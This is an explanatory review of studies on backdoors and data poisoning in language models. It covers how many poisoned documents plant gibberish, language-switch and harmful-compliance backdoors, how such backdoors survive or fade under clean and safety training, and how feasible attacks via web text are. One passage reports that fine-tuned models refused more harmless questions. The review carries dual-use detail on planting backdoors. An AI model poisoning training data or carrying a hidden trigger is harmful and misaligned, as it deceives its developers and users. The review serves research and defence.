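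Poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The researchers plot the increases on a scale that runs only to 25 percentage points, so the effect is much weaker than the one for gibberish. The test also compares the probabilities of two prepared sentences, and a shift in those won't always change what an assistant writes when a user asks the question.

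The poison for this goal must have repeated the same short exchanges a great many times to fill the 0.1%. A hundred comparisons with forty questions each make only 4,000 exchanges, which would have to average 25,000 tokens each to reach 100 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that plain English text of this kind would get past most filters, which is probably true of filters that look for junk. But they added the poison to a corpus that had already been filtered, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the poison deduplication would have removed.

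### Why the jailbreak attack fell short

The researchers tried to plant the jailbreak with conversations in which a harmful request and the trigger lead to an unsafe answer. They then gave the finished assistants harmful requests from a public benchmark, followed by the trigger, and used the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge whether the answers were safe. The poisoned assistants were no less safe than the clean ones.

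Zhang and colleagues at first concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor. In the final version, they withdrew this explanation and wrote that the models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training. If so, the experiment did not test whether post-training can clean up a poisoned model, because there was no working backdoor to remove.

The revised account fits what the models wrote. When the trigger was present, their answers were often incoherent, with hints of unsafe content, so the poison had affected their output. A model can produce gibberish or copy its prompt without understanding the request. To comply with a harmful request, it has to write a coherent and relevant answer, and these models had seen too little text to do that well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the jailbreak needs more poisoned examples than the other goals, and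 say that a more capable model might learn it with enough poison. However, the only published evidence for the revised account is a sample answer from the 7-billion-parameter model before post-training, with no success rate for the base models.

So the null result is weak evidence about larger models with longer training. Still, success with gibberish shouldn't be treated as a stand-in for success with harmful behaviour, since the same poison rate in the same models produced gibberish but not harmful behaviour.

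### How low the rate could go

Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat every attack at lower rates, so they chose the strongest one, denial of service. They pretrained all five model sizes again with 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of the tokens poisoned. At 0.01%, the results were similar to those at 0.1%. At 0.001%, or one million tokens, the backdoor still clearly worked after SFT and DPO, and this is the lowest rate they describe as effective. Because the rates tested were a factor of ten apart, the true threshold could lie anywhere between 0.0001% and 0.001%.

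"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" treats even its highest poisoning rate, 0.1%, as within an attacker's reach. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the OLMo training data, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker can poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of the corpus. This calculation overestimates the attacker's reach because the 6.5% is a share of articles, and the attacker would have to replace the whole text of each one to poison the same share of tokens. The paper's lowest rate, 0.001%, is easier to justify because it requires less than a two-hundredth of the text in that estimate.

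The researchers trained their models on about 5% of the full OLMo corpus and judged the resulting loss of ability small enough for the models to reasonably approximate those that companies release. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of that size. Their smallest, with 604 million parameters, averaged 47%. Because only four points separated the largest and smallest models, the study could not reliably detect whether more capable models are easier to poison. The lack of a pattern in three of the four goals is therefore weak evidence that capability makes no difference.

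### Medical misinformation in the corpus

Alber, Yang and colleagues studied medical misinformation in training data, in work that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. According to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government website about patient safety, the researchers simulated an attack by implanting false medical information in a popular training dataset, then examined whether the resulting models were harmful. NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm.

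Zhang and colleagues could still plant a gibberish backdoor at this same rate, but the two results are hard to compare directly. The medical attack resembles belief manipulation, where the poison competes with whatever else the corpus contains on the subject. Because the attack targeted particular medical topics, the poison's share of the whole corpus can understate its share of the text on those topics. If honest text about some drug makes up 0.01% of a corpus, for example, poison amounting to another 0.001% would be one token in eleven of everything the model reads about that drug. A trigger phrase may occur nowhere else in the corpus, in which case it would have no honest text to compete with.

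Whether poisoning instills a false belief may depend on the balance between false and accurate text about that subject, rather than on the poisoned share of the whole corpus or the number of poisoned documents. If so, an attacker would do best with obscure subjects, which have few accurate pages.

### Whether larger models learn more from the same examples

The fine-tuning studies found different effects of model size. When Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples, their 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the planted errors as their 770-million-parameter model. In their second attack, which aimed to make the model produce useless output on any task, the largest model was harder to poison than the smaller ones. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, reports that Rando and Tramèr saw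 no substantial difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024, published at the AAAI conference in 2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues objected that Wan's comparison covered only three sizes from one model series and had no error bars. They therefore fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every training set contained 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, and they trained each model on its set for five epochs.

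The researchers used poisoned examples to try to plant three behaviours: giving helpful answers to harmful requests, writing commentary hostile to one American politician, and writing insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year, which is a backdoor. After each pass through the data, they scored the model's answers to test questions with help from GPT-4o mini, and subtracted its score from before fine-tuning. They then regressed this gain on the logarithm of the number of parameters, controlling for the poison rate and for differences between the model series.

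The table converts their results after the fifth pass into the extra gain for a model ten times larger, assuming they used natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of finding a trend at least this strong if model size had no effect.

| Planted behaviour | Range of the score | Extra gain for a model ten times larger | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
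| Political bias | −1 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code after a trigger | −1 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models learned more from the same examples in the first two cases. The backdoor showed the same trend, but it could easily be due to chance. That uncertainty matters because the backdoor is the closest of the three to the attacks that interest pretraining researchers.

Gemma 2, a series from Google, was the exception. Its larger models seem to have learned less than its smaller ones. The estimated probability of this was 96% for the harmful answers and over 99.9% for the political bias, but only 64% for the backdoor. Bowen and colleagues had singled out Gemma 2 after seeing its results, which tends to exaggerate how unusual a series is, so they used estimates that correct for this. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the largest unusually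 robust. When they left the series out, the trend became significant for all three behaviours, with one marginal exception after the first pass. This result deserves some caution because it depends on excluding the main counterexample.

The researchers also fine-tuned four OpenAI models through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. Only GPT-4o mini learned the coding backdoor, which it did moderately well at the 2% poisoning rate. These were leading models in 2024, but OpenAI has since released much stronger ones, so the results are best treated as historical.

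To explain the trend, Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, or that their safety training may be easier to undo. Only the first explanation would clearly apply to pretraining, which comes before safety training. If it is right, it supports part of the case against a fixed share. The experiment can't show whether needing fewer examples makes up for the dilution of poisoned data in larger datasets, because every model trained on the same 5,000 examples.

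These fine-tuning results also may not apply to pretraining. The lowest non-zero rate in this study, 0.5% of examples, is 500 times the 0.001% of tokens that was enough for the gibberish attack in pretraining, although the units differ. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that poison scraped from the web might make up a far smaller share of the data than anything they tested. They found no strong sign that the effect of model size weakens at lower rates, but that analysis was exploratory and stopped at 0.5%. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory, and left the original ones fixed. Zhang and colleagues doubt that learning from scratch works in the same way as fine-tuning.

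### A required share or a required number

By early 2025, experiments had shown that a very small share of poisoned tokens can plant a simple behaviour during pretraining, and that the behaviour can last through clean SFT and DPO. None of these studies could show how much text an attacker would need to write to poison a model with a much larger corpus.

In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% of the tokens was always one million tokens, because every model had the same corpus of 100 billion. Their results are equally compatible with two rules. Under one rule, the attacker needs 0.001% of the tokens, whatever the size of the corpus. Under the other, the attacker needs about a million tokens, and the 0.001% only reflects the corpus that the researchers happened to use. The two rules give very different answers for other corpora:

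| Training corpus | Poison needed if the share matters | Poison needed if the number matters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| 260 billion tokens (Chinchilla-optimal for 13 billion parameters) | 2.6 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 14 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| 5.5 trillion tokens (larger Olmo 3 model) | 55 million tokens | 1 million tokens |

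Training models of five sizes did not help to distinguish between the rules, because every model was trained on the same amount of clean text, which is what would dilute the poison. The models also differed in how thoroughly they were trained. The smallest was trained on about 166 tokens per parameter, and only the two largest, with about 25 and 14, were near the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of 20.

Lowering the poison rate did not separate the effect of the share from the effect of the amount either, because each tenfold cut in the share also cut the number of poisoned tokens tenfold. The fine-tuning experiments of Bowen and colleagues have the same limitation, because 2% always meant 100 poisoned examples and 0.5% always meant 25.

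In 2021, Carlini and Terzis separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share in small image models, by keeping 300 poisoned images while enlarging the dataset. Zhang and colleagues proposed that language model developers plant harmless backdoors at several rates in their own large training runs and check afterward which ones had worked. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested number against share directly in language models, by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while the pretraining corpus grew more than twentyfold.

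## The 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They carried out the study with Anthropic and a machine learning group at the University of Oxford, and released it as a preprint in October 2025. Souly and colleagues' paper appears on the Oxford group's publication list without a journal or conference, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

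The researchers pretrained models from scratch with a backdoor that produces gibberish, resumed the pretraining of an existing model with a backdoor that changes the language of its output, and fine-tuned two finished assistants. The runs from scratch most closely resemble an outside attack, because a few poisoned documents were scattered through a whole pretraining corpus. The other experiments took less compute and let the researchers vary factors they kept fixed in the large runs.

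### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The main experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size, so the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus.

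These runs alone could not isolate the effect of clean text, because the larger models were also trained on more data. If a large model needs no more poison than a small one, dilution may have no effect, or large models may learn just enough faster to offset it. The researchers therefore also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, which changed the amount of clean text without changing model size. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations of size, data and poison three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

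Each poisoned document consisted of an excerpt from an ordinary document, the trigger, and a run of random tokens. Anthropic puts 250 of these documents at roughly 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each, but its description of their construction implies a maximum of about 1,200 each. Random tokens may split into more tokens when they are converted to text and tokenized again, which could explain the difference. If the documents were shorter than 1,680 tokens, the poisoned shares given below are too high, and the result is slightly stronger than those shares suggest.

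At 1,680 tokens per document, 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest model received at the standard ratio, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the largest model received.

### How the researchers measured gibberish

The researchers took 300 excerpts of clean text and had each model continue them, once with the trigger at the end and once without. They then calculated the perplexity of the continuations:

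perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability of each token in the continuation. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The reported increase is the perplexity with the trigger minus the perplexity without it. According to Anthropic, an increase above 50 already indicates clearly degraded text. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed below about 30 in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models.

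This measure is an average increase in perplexity, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted the share of answers above a fixed perplexity. An average doesn't show whether almost every continuation is gibberish or a smaller number have extremely high scores. Anthropic prints two samples from a 13-billion-parameter model, and both are plainly gibberish, but two samples are too few to show how often this happens.

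Because this test works on a base model, the researchers could repeat it at regular intervals during pretraining to see when the backdoor appeared and whether it was present at the end.

### Why a fixed share does not fit the results

A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model. With 250 or 500, the backdoor worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 in each case. The table gives approximate increases late in training for the models at the standard ratio, based on Anthropic's descriptions of its charts.

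| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Increase with 250 documents | Increase with 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 | 355 to 460 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 | 355 to 460 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 | 355 to 460 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 | 355 to 460 |

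The failures with 100 documents show that no single required share of the training data can explain the results, at least for this backdoor. A hundred documents contain about 168,000 tokens, or 0.0014% of the standard corpus for the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters. The attack failed at that share, although a share nearly nine times smaller succeeded in the largest model. It also failed when 600-million-parameter models were trained on half the usual data, which raised the share to 0.0028%.

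A comparison with the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues could not have shown this, because they did not establish where the threshold lay between 0.0001% and 0.001% of tokens. The 13-billion-parameter runs used 0.00016%, which is within that range.

Anthropic also plots perplexity against the number of poisoned documents a model has been trained on so far. In the two largest models, the trigger had little effect for about the first 100 to 125 documents. Perplexity then climbed steeply, reaching 450 to 600 after 200 to 300 documents. The rise came after about 100 to 200 documents in the 2-billion-parameter models and 150 to 250 in the smallest ones. Runs with only 100 poisoned documents ended before perplexity could rise this way.

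The figure of 250 documents is the middle of the three amounts that the researchers tried, so it is not a measured minimum. The larger models might well have learned the backdoor from fewer than 200.

When the researchers halved or doubled the clean data, the rise still came after about the same number of poisoned documents. This is the study's best evidence that dilution matters little, because the size of the model did not change. But it covers only a fourfold range of data and the two smaller model sizes.

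The title of the study calls the required number of documents "near-constant", which allows for small differences between models. With 250 documents, the backdoor appeared later and more weakly in the smallest model than in the others, so larger models seem to need slightly fewer documents, if they differ at all. Each combination had only three runs, so small differences could be noise. The exact heights of the curves are also uncertain, because one of Anthropic's chart descriptions puts the increase in perplexity for the 2-billion-parameter model above 400, while another puts the same model's perplexity after the trigger at only about 200 to 320. Both figures are far above 50, so the attack worked in either case.

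### A backdoor that switches from English to German

Producing gibberish is unusually simple to learn, since the model only has to stop writing sensible text. For the next experiments, Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger, while still writing coherent text that fits what came before. Success is easy to measure, and greater capability alone doesn't raise a model's score, as it might if the researchers were grading how harmful its answers were.

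The researchers planted this backdoor in Pythia, a series of open models from the non-profit EleutherAI. EleutherAI had published copies of each model from many points in its training, along with the settings needed to resume it. The researchers could therefore load a partly trained version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, restore its training state, and continue training with poisoned text mixed in.

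At each training step, the model processes one batch of text, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters once. Each of Pythia's batches contains 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens in total. The researchers varied the number of poisoned passages in each poisoned batch and how often poisoned batches occurred. They give the length of this phase as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another, and it isn't clear from their appendix which is right.

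When the researchers spaced the poisoned batches further apart, the attack took more steps to succeed, but the model needed to see the same number of poisoned passages. The proportion of poison within each poisoned batch mattered more. When it was higher, the attack needed slightly fewer steps but more poisoned passages in total. The researchers suspect that success depends partly on how many separate adjustments to the model involve poison. The model is adjusted once per batch, so a hundred poisoned passages contribute to only one adjustment if they share a batch, but to a hundred if each is in a different batch. If the researchers are right, each poisoned document is more effective when the documents are scattered at random through a huge corpus than when they appear together.

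### Poisoning at different points in pretraining

The researchers also tested whether a model is harder to poison after training on more clean text. They took copies of Pythia from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps, so the last copy had trained on about four times as much clean text as the first. They then trained each copy on ten batches in which every passage was poisoned. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, as training goes on. The researchers used the same rate for all three copies to keep other conditions equal.

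All three copies reached a high attack success rate after four batches. With Pythia's original learning rates, they needed roughly the same number, although the results for the earliest copy were noisier.

Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned passages, about sixteen times the 250 documents in the main experiment. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the behaviour, the density and the learning rate all differed, but they do show that the figure of 250 is specific to one backdoor and one training set-up. In these experiments, the amount of poisoned data needed stays roughly constant as clean data grows, if everything else is fixed.

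To summarise the relationship, the researchers used a program that searches for simple equations that fit the data. For Pythia it produced:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^b)

The results make sense if b is the number of fully poisoned batches, in which case the equation gives success rates of about 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. It contains no term for the amount of clean data. The researchers warn that many other equations would fit almost as well, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations could produce a different one. The equation describes three starting points in one model, and gives little basis for predicting what would happen in a corpus a hundred times larger.

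### How clean training weakens the backdoor

After the poisoned phase, the researchers resumed training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor faded. In one run, they poisoned five batches at step 142,000 and then completed the remaining 995 steps of Pythia's original schedule on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. A logarithmic decline is about as large between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so the backdoor weakened quickly at first and then more and more slowly. It still worked part of the time at the end of the run.

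Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when the input contained text similar to the trigger. Its accuracy on these near-triggers soon returned to almost 100% during clean training. Its behaviour on ordinary text was normal throughout. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the scores the researchers themselves measured for the original model.

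In Pythia's training, 1,700 steps cover about 3.6 billion tokens, or a little over 1% of the full run. Developers may train on much more clean text than this after the main stage of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues gave their Olmo 3 models at least another 150 billion tokens of selected text and long documents before post-training. If those stages contained no poison, a backdoor would have to last through about forty times as much clean text as it did in this experiment. If the logarithmic pattern held that far, the extra training would weaken the backdoor only about half as much as the first 1,700 steps did, but the experiment gives no evidence on whether it would hold.

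The runs from scratch provide little evidence about whether a backdoor fades with further clean training, because poisoned documents kept appearing until nearly the end. With 250 documents at random positions, on average only 0.4% of training remains after the last one. The runs do show that learning can accumulate across long gaps. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor even though it trained on an average of about a billion tokens of clean text between one poisoned document and the next.

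### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

The remaining experiments concern attackers who can poison fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The training data mixed harmless conversations, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to test both this backdoor and the switch to German on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then.

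The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate hardly changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. After training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo switched to German in more than 80% of tests, whatever the size of the dataset. Those examples made up 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. Because of the cost, the researchers ran most experiments on the largest dataset only once.

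The equation that the program found for Llama gives a sense of how weak the effect of clean data was:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

In this equation, n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. With 20 poisoned examples, it predicts a success rate of 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in a dataset of 100,000. With 50, it predicts about 85% in both. If the dataset grew a hundredfold, an attacker would need only three or four more examples to keep the same success rate. The equation for GPT-3.5-turbo has the same general form, but as printed it predicts 80% success after 32 to 37 examples, while the experiments required 50 to 90. This mismatch, which rounding could explain, is a reason to trust the measured ranges over the equations.

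The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. The researchers varied GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate sixteenfold while keeping the total at 1,000 examples. Reaching an 80% success rate took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. An attacker doesn't choose the learning rate and usually won't know it, so they couldn't calculate in advance how many poisoned examples they need, even if that number is constant across datasets.

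GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the model's size, the training method or the learning rate.

The Llama model got worse at ordinary tasks after fine-tuning, though the poison doesn't seem to be the reason. On 100 questions from a simple science test, the original model got 95% right, a version fine-tuned without poison got 50%, and one fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 got 75%. Some of the loss came from the format, because the models were fine-tuned to write free answers but the test was multiple choice. The models also refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous. The original refused 6%, the version without poison 29%, and the poisoned one 39%. A developer would notice changes this large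 but would have no reason to attribute them to a backdoor, because they also appear without one.

### Placing the poison first or last

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers shuffled the poisoned examples among the clean ones. They also tried placing them all at the beginning or all at the end of Llama's training.

The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were shuffled among the clean ones. Putting them at the end of training worked about as well with at least 100 poisoned examples, but failed with fewer. Putting them at the beginning was mostly ineffective after the model had trained on the clean examples that followed. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero regardless of the number of poisoned examples. This contrasts with the slow fading of the backdoor in Pythia and shows that a developer can sometimes remove a backdoor through ordinary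 training without knowing that it exists.

Twenty poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. The researchers infer that training on harmless examples first made the backdoor harder to learn, although such training did not completely remove a backdoor already learned from 20 examples. They suspect some change in the model's parameters but say they have no good explanation.

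When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poisoned examples shuffled into the data worked about as well as before, but those placed at the end had very little effect because the updates to the model were tiny by then. The number of poisoned examples therefore determines success only if they are spread through the training. This condition is plausible for web text, since developers normally shuffle their data and an outside attacker can't control the order.

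### A simulated safety stage

Souly and colleagues did not post-train the 72 models, but they tested whether a simple imitation of safety training would remove the switch to German. Safety training teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. In the imitation, German questions stood for harmful requests and English answers for harmless answers.

The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that had been trained on 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and at least 100 reduced its success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. The researchers also trained poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 corrective examples, after first training some of them to follow instructions with a public dataset of 52,000 examples. The success rate fell almost to zero, with or without the instruction training.

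These results qualify the main finding, because they suggest that a backdoor can be easy to plant and also easy to remove. They are not strong evidence that real post-training would remove one, because the corrective examples taught the model to answer in English, the exact opposite of what the backdoor taught it. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target it so directly, although safety training does cover the obvious case of harmful requests. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the researchers add that OpenAI's service probably changes only a small number of parameters, so both the backdoor and its removal may have been unusually shallow.

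The researchers write that they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to persist through realistic safety post-training. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish can persist through clean SFT and DPO, and later studies have tested other behaviours.

### Small models trained on far more text

The largest models in the study were trained on 260 billion tokens. None of the 72 models exceeded twice the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Developers often go much further, a practice called over-training. The earlier OLMo-7B, for example, was trained at 17.5 times the optimal ratio. The experiments can't fully answer an objection based on this practice.

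Clean data may weaken poison by diluting it, while larger models offset this by learning more from each example. If so, the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant when model size and training data grow together in the Chinchilla ratio, as Souly and colleagues observed. It would rise for a small model trained on much more text, because the poison would be more diluted but the model would not learn more from each example.

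The runs with half and double data are evidence against a strong effect of this kind, since the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. The Pythia experiments are too, since the latest copy had been trained on a little over twice its Chinchilla-optimal amount. Zhang and colleagues trained their smallest model, with 604 million parameters, on about eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, and they report that one million poisoned tokens in this corpus still worked. That is about 2.4 times the poison in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. These results are compatible with a modest increase in the required number of poisoned documents, but an increase fully proportional to the clean text looks unlikely, at least for gibberish and up to about eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

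A direct test would have needed little computation compared with the rest of the study. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 17.5 times its Chinchilla-optimal amount of data takes 210 billion tokens and, by the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, about one twenty-seventh of the computation for a single 13-billion-parameter run. This test would show whether 250 poisoned documents are still enough at the ratios of tokens to parameters that developers use.

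The other large gap is that the study doesn't show how many poisoned documents it takes to plant harmful behaviour during pretraining. The models trained from scratch learned only to produce gibberish, and the German backdoor is also harmless in itself. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier work had found it harder to plant vulnerable code or to bypass safety training. The fine-tuning experiments with harmful requests don't settle the question, because Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo could already write coherent answers before they were poisoned. Hu and colleagues later found that, after post-training, a 4-billion-parameter agent whose training data included 2,500 poisoned documents ran a planted command on only 1.4% of test prompts. Their experiment differs too much from this study to show how many documents harmful behaviour would require, but it is a good reason not to assume that 250 would be enough.

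### "Any size" and the reasons for publishing

Anthropic headlined its public account *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, but writes in the text below that it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Two of the researchers wrote on the Oxford group's website that the backdoor works "regardless of model size or training data volume". The evidence supports the narrower claim in the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, that as few as 250 documents could poison every model the researchers tested. The trend across four model sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, is a reason to worry about larger models, but it does not establish the headline's claim about models of any size.

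The Independent quoted Alan Turing Institute researchers Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, who thought an attacker could fairly easily create, for example, 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Getting them past Wikipedia's editors and into a training corpus is harder than writing them. At the 6.5% success rate that Carlini and colleagues had estimated, 250 altered articles would take about 3,800 edits. Documents that consist largely of random tokens are also an obvious target for filters. The study's 72 training runs avoided both obstacles because the researchers put the poisoned documents into the corpus themselves.

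The researchers argue that attacks become easier as training datasets grow, because there are more places where someone could insert malicious text while the amount needed stays nearly the same. The training experiments support the claim about the amount, but the number of places depends on how developers collect and filter their data, which the study did not examine.

Souly and colleagues accept that publishing their findings could encourage people to try such attacks. They published anyway because earlier studies had already described the attacks and argued that poisoning pretraining data was practical. They also had not demonstrated an end-to-end attack, and they released neither their code nor their poisoned data. They hope defenders will stop assuming that a dataset's size protects it, and develop methods to find a few hundred poisoned documents in a very large corpus.

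Anthropic adds that the finding is less useful to attackers, whose main difficulty was always getting their text into a training set. This is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with the same account's claim that poisoning may be more feasible than people believed. If access is the main difficulty, needing fewer documents helps an attacker only to the extent that it makes access easier. It probably does help when each page has its own small chance of reaching the corpus, because an attacker who needs 250 successes can tolerate many more failures than one who needs 155,000.

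## Theories of why the count might matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues showed that a near-constant number of poisoned documents could plant their gibberish backdoor as models and datasets grew, but not why. Predictions about larger models or other attacks depend on the reason. If it is that larger models learn faster, the number should stay constant only while models and datasets grow together. If it is that clean text doesn't interfere with what a model learns about a rare trigger, the number could stay constant in a dataset of any size, but an attack on a common subject would need more poison as the dataset grew.

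### Larger models may learn more from each example

Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments gave some support to the idea that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset dilution. Researchers studying memorisation have since tested both effects in pretraining.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, artificial biographies, test questions and other texts into both corpora, repeating each text up to 256 times. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The researchers measured how well the models recognised or reproduced the texts.

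The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one from the same number of repeats. But on nearly all tasks, it memorised less when those repeats were spread through 500 billion tokens than through 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, which seems to contradict what Souly and colleagues found. The experiment shows that a corpus five times larger weakens memorisation, but not that a developer would have to repeat a text five times as often to restore it, as would be the case if memorisation required a fixed share of the corpus.

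When Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the clean data without changing the size of the model, it seems to have made little difference to how well backdoors worked. This counts against the idea that larger models' better learning is the whole explanation, since dilution had little effect for better learning to offset.

The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. To reproduce a passage, a model must store many particular words in order, whereas the gibberish backdoor requires one association between a trigger and a kind of output. Memorisation scores also rise gradually, so they may show a modest loss that is hard to see in a backdoor that is already very strong. The studies also covered different ranges of training data. The smaller Hubble model trained on up to 22 times its Chinchilla-optimal amount, so its results add to the doubt about whether a constant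 count would hold for small models trained for very long.

### Learning may require many separate updates

Souly and colleagues conjecture that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. A gradient step adjusts the model's parameters after each batch, in the direction that would most quickly reduce its error on that batch. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so adding more poison to one batch can't fully replace further steps.

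This would explain the near-constant count, because documents scattered through a huge corpus almost never share a batch. If the models trained from scratch used batches of 2.1 million tokens, as Pythia did, the 250 poisoned documents would fall into about 245 different batches in the smallest model's standard run and nearly 250 in the largest model's. The numbers of documents and poisoned steps would be nearly equal, so these runs can't show which one matters.

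The conjecture comes from the Pythia experiments in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the passages in a poisoned batch contained poison, so their results aren't an independent test of it. A better test would be to pretrain models with different batch sizes on the same poisoned documents.

No fixed number of poisoned steps fits all the results. Pythia learned to switch to German after four steps on fully poisoned batches. GPT-3.5-turbo, which Souly and colleagues fine-tuned with one example per step, needed 50 to 90 poisoned steps to learn the same behaviour. The models and training methods differed, but the amount of poison in each step presumably matters too. Step size also matters, since GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

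Models also forget between steps. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports that forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps, and proposes a "learnability threshold", the longest interval at which a fact can recur and still be learned. Smaller batches make the model forget faster and so shorten the threshold. Wei and colleagues found that the final model had not memorised texts inserted only during the first quarter of training, whereas texts inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than texts spread throughout.

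If backdoors have a similar threshold, a constant number of documents would stop working in a sufficiently large corpus. Souly and colleagues' largest models still learned the backdoor when poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart on average, but 250 documents would be about 22 billion tokens apart in the larger Olmo 3 model's 5.5-trillion-token pretraining run. The experiments give no direct evidence about gaps that long.

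### A rare trigger may have no competition

As the comparison with medical misinformation suggested, a rare trigger may have almost no clean text to compete with, however large the corpus is.

A simple counting model illustrates the idea. It is not a finding from any of these studies. Suppose that some context leads to the bad output in n_p poisoned documents and to ordinary text in n_c clean ones. If the model gives the bad output a probability of p, its total prediction error on these documents is:

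error = −n_p × ln(p) − n_c × ln(1 − p)

The error is smallest when p matches the proportion in the data:

p = n_p ÷ (n_p + n_c)

With a unique trigger, n_c is zero however large the corpus is, so p is 100%. The table shows what happens with 250 poisoned documents if the context also appears in one clean document per million.

| Clean documents in the corpus | Clean documents with the same context | Chance of the bad output | Chance with a unique trigger |
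|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 96% | 100% |
| 100 million | 100 | 71% | 100% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 20% | 100% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 2% | 100% |

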